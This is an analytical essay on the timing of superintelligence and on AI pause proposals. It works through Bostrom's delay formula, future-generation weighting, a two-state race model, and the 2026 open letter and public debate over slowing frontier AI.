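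### The best launch date for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He argues that for them, launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If a successful launch would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33 percent.

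Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls, and let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Then

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or no delay at all if the result is negative. The next table starts from a 50 percent risk. One column treats all future years as equally valuable, and the other discounts them by 3 percent a year.

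| Yearly reduction in risk from research | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29 years |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |

If research makes no progress, whether launching is worthwhile depends on the discount rate, which is a value assumption. Without discounting, a 50 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth far more than 40 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 and the 40 years about 18. A 50 percent chance of the longer life is then worth about 16, so launching is worse than not launching.

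A different forecast can also reverse the choice between launching and waiting. Someone who doesn't discount should launch now if research achieves nothing, but should wait more than nine years if it cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If research halves the risk every year, the two people no longer disagree, because both should wait 3.9 years.

A serious weakness is that life expectancy is an average. A launch that killed 97 people out of every 100 and let the other three live for 1,400 years would also pass the first test, because it would give the group 4,200 years of life in total, compared with 4,000 without the launch. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can stand for the fraction of people expected to die. Many patients who would accept the surgery for themselves would refuse to impose that trade-off on a city.

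In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly until AGI exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom left future generations for later work, though his formula helps to show what they would change. It implies that people now alive should wait until the risk has fallen to

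(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes eight months. The wait is so short because about 2.5 percent of the people the launch might save die every year.

Someone who cares mainly about the people who could live over the next million years has less reason to hurry. Deaths from heart disease don't end humanity's future, so for her the main drawback of waiting is the yearly chance, *h*, that something other than AI will. She should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), which gives humanity the best chance of surviving both dangers. If *h* is 0.1 percent and research progresses at the same rate as before, that is about 0.9 percent, and getting there from 20 percent takes 29 years. Both people have the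 same forecasts, but they disagree about whose deaths count against waiting.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) modeled a similar choice. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

The definition of catastrophe matters here too. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, and he now warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Suppose the chance of this happening is 0.9 percent in each year of a pause. Someone who considers stagnation as bad as extinction then has an *h* of 1 percent, and her best wait falls from 29 years to eight. Someone who uses the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers only extinction and collapse, would still wait 29 years.

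Caring about future people doesn't always favor caution. When Jones gave the future more weight, with *γ* at 2 and an AI that brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk of extinction fell from 7 to 3 percent if death rates stayed the same, but rose from 30 to 91 percent if the AI halved them. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who adds up everyone's well-being over all time should accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve it.

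This result depends on the forecast that death rates would never improve without the AI. If ordinary medicine would halve them by 2150, the AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the case for risking the whole future on it would be much weaker.

### Whether two rivals would both stop

Jones and Bostrom both treat the decision as if one person could make it for the whole world. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, each choosing whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The payoffs are:

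- 1 for a state that wins safely
- 1 − *W* for a state that loses safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- −*C* for both if uncontrolled superintelligence causes a catastrophe

If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and if it paused there is none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. A mutual pause is stable if neither state would do better by breaking it. The state that is behind is more tempted, so the condition is

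*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *P* − 1,

where *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both pause and *B* measures how much speed a racer gains.

In one of the paper's main cases, two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with *B* at 1.5. The pause is stable if *C* is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But between 1.6 and 8.9, each state would still race if it expected the other to, so a pause depends on trust, as in Katzke and Futerman's account of the race. Above 8.9, a state should pause whatever its rival does.

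A pause can last if both governments set *C*, the weight they give to the badness of a catastrophe, at 2, but they would break it if they set *C* at 1. The forecast of risk can also change the outcome. If racing carries only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and the speed gained shrinks in proportion as the model requires, the threshold *C* for a stable pause rises to 2.9, so two governments with a *C* of 2 would race.

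Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium needn't conflict with a state's interests, as critics often assume it must. But in their model, a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence later and win, with no risk of catastrophe. By setting the payoffs this way, they assume that the time gained makes superintelligence completely safe, which is one of the main forecasts in dispute. They also leave out the problem of verifying that a rival has stopped. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

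They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. The trend in policy is less clear than they suggest. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The public dispute of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, as signatories. According to Fortune (2026), the employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

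An open letter from employees at the biggest AI companies asked for a way to slow AI development later, not for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported instead that the employees had urged the government to slow development. Someone could sign the letter because she wants a slowdown immediately, or because she expects one to be necessary in 2028 but hopes it won't be.

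Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. This is the same trust problem as in the game between two states. A chief executive who wants everyone to slow down, but expects that nobody else will unless forced to, can sign the letter and keep training larger models without contradicting himself.

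Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, follows the same logic. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step alone, but the other two can't work unless competitors join.

Opponents also talk mostly about rivals. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. Trump opposes a slowdown too, and Clayton, who runs his AI task force, has stressed the danger of not being first. Someone could agree that a unilateral moratorium would help China and still support an international one. An opponent who considers finishing second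 to China nearly as bad as extinction would be much harder to persuade, because for them even a small chance of Chinese cheating would outweigh the benefits.

Other campaigners want a full halt. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The first condition concerns a forecast and the second, who has the right to decide. Someone certain that superintelligence would be safe could still think that nobody should build it without the public's consent.

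Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further. Bostrom describes their proposal as a treaty with no end date, under which nations would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. Even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

They may therefore disagree with Bostrom mainly about forecasts, since they expect almost certain doom. If the risk is 99 percent and research can't reduce it, launching gives people now alive an average of 14 more years instead of the 40 they would have without it, so Bostrom's own values would also support a permanent ban. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of 16 years. Someone who shares Bostrom's more moderate forecasts but gives full weight to future generations could also support a pause of several decades.

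The table sorts the main questions in the dispute.

| Question | Answer that favors going ahead | Answer that favors a pause | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rivals stop? | They would take the lead | They would, if they feared losing control and could check on each other | Forecast |
| Would the time produce safety research? | Not much until AGI exists to study | Enough to cut the risk substantially | Forecast |
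| Would a sudden catch-up follow? | Chips and algorithms would keep improving | Not if the pause covered those too | Forecast |
| How much do delayed cures matter? | People dying now can't wait | Everyone else shouldn't have to take the risk | Value |
| How much do future people count? | Less than people now alive | As much as anyone | Value |

The row on delayed cures also contains a forecast. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people die every six months. A six-month pause would lead to that many additional deaths only if superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of them soon after its launch. If clinical trials and manufacturing took another decade, the pause would still delay every cure by six months, but many of the people dying today would have died anyway.

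### Which pause people mean

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "pause". Bostrom compares several versions, and each depends on a different forecast.

| Version | When it ends | Forecast that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer stops alone | When a competitor catches up | How large the lead is |
| One government imposes a moratorium | When officials lift it | Whether the work moves abroad or into the military |
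| The US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period | On an agreed date | Whether inspectors can confirm that data centers are idle |
| All nations prohibit new frontier systems | When they agree to end it, if ever | Whether the ban becomes permanent or its enforcers too powerful |

A developer that pauses alone doesn't need inspectors or a new authority, and its pause can't become permanent. But Bostrom thinks developers' current leads are a few months at most, so pausing alone would gain very little time. A global prohibition could gain decades but would need a worldwide enforcer. Someone who fears concentration of power could therefore reasonably support a developer's own pause and oppose a global one.

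The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI system to study. In one of his scenarios, research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year before AGI, then at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first few months afterward and 25 percent for the next twelve months. If the risk starts at 20 percent, a six-month pause before AGI lowers it to about 19 percent, while a six-month pause immediately after AGI lowers it to about 13 percent. Both pauses delay the benefits equally, but the later one reduces the risk nearly seven times as much.

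Those rates are Bostrom's guesses, and nobody has studied an AGI system to check them. A later pause might also be harder to arrange, because every competitor would be close to its goal. That difficulty is a good reason to develop tools for a pause before anyone agrees to use them, as the July letter asked.

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If developers can afford twice as much computing power each year, a three-year ban on larger training runs would let them start a run eight times larger the day the ban ended. Extending the ban to chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would reduce this danger but require much more intrusive enforcement.

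The effect of a pause also depends on which activity stops. Fortune reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after finding capabilities similar to those that led to the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. Delaying a release can reduce misuse, but it does little to prevent AI systems from automating AI research, the danger that concerned the July signatories, because a company can continue that research with an unreleased model.

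Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, would oppose a short-lived, weakly enforced pause but is open to other kinds. If a poll asked one question about "a pause", he could answer either way, depending on which kind he had in mind. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire shows why someone worried about AI might take this position. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would do more good. If some developers ignore it, the least careful ones gain ground. Someone who opposes a short, weakly enforced pause and someone who supports a verified international one could agree about how bad every outcome would be and what each pause would do.
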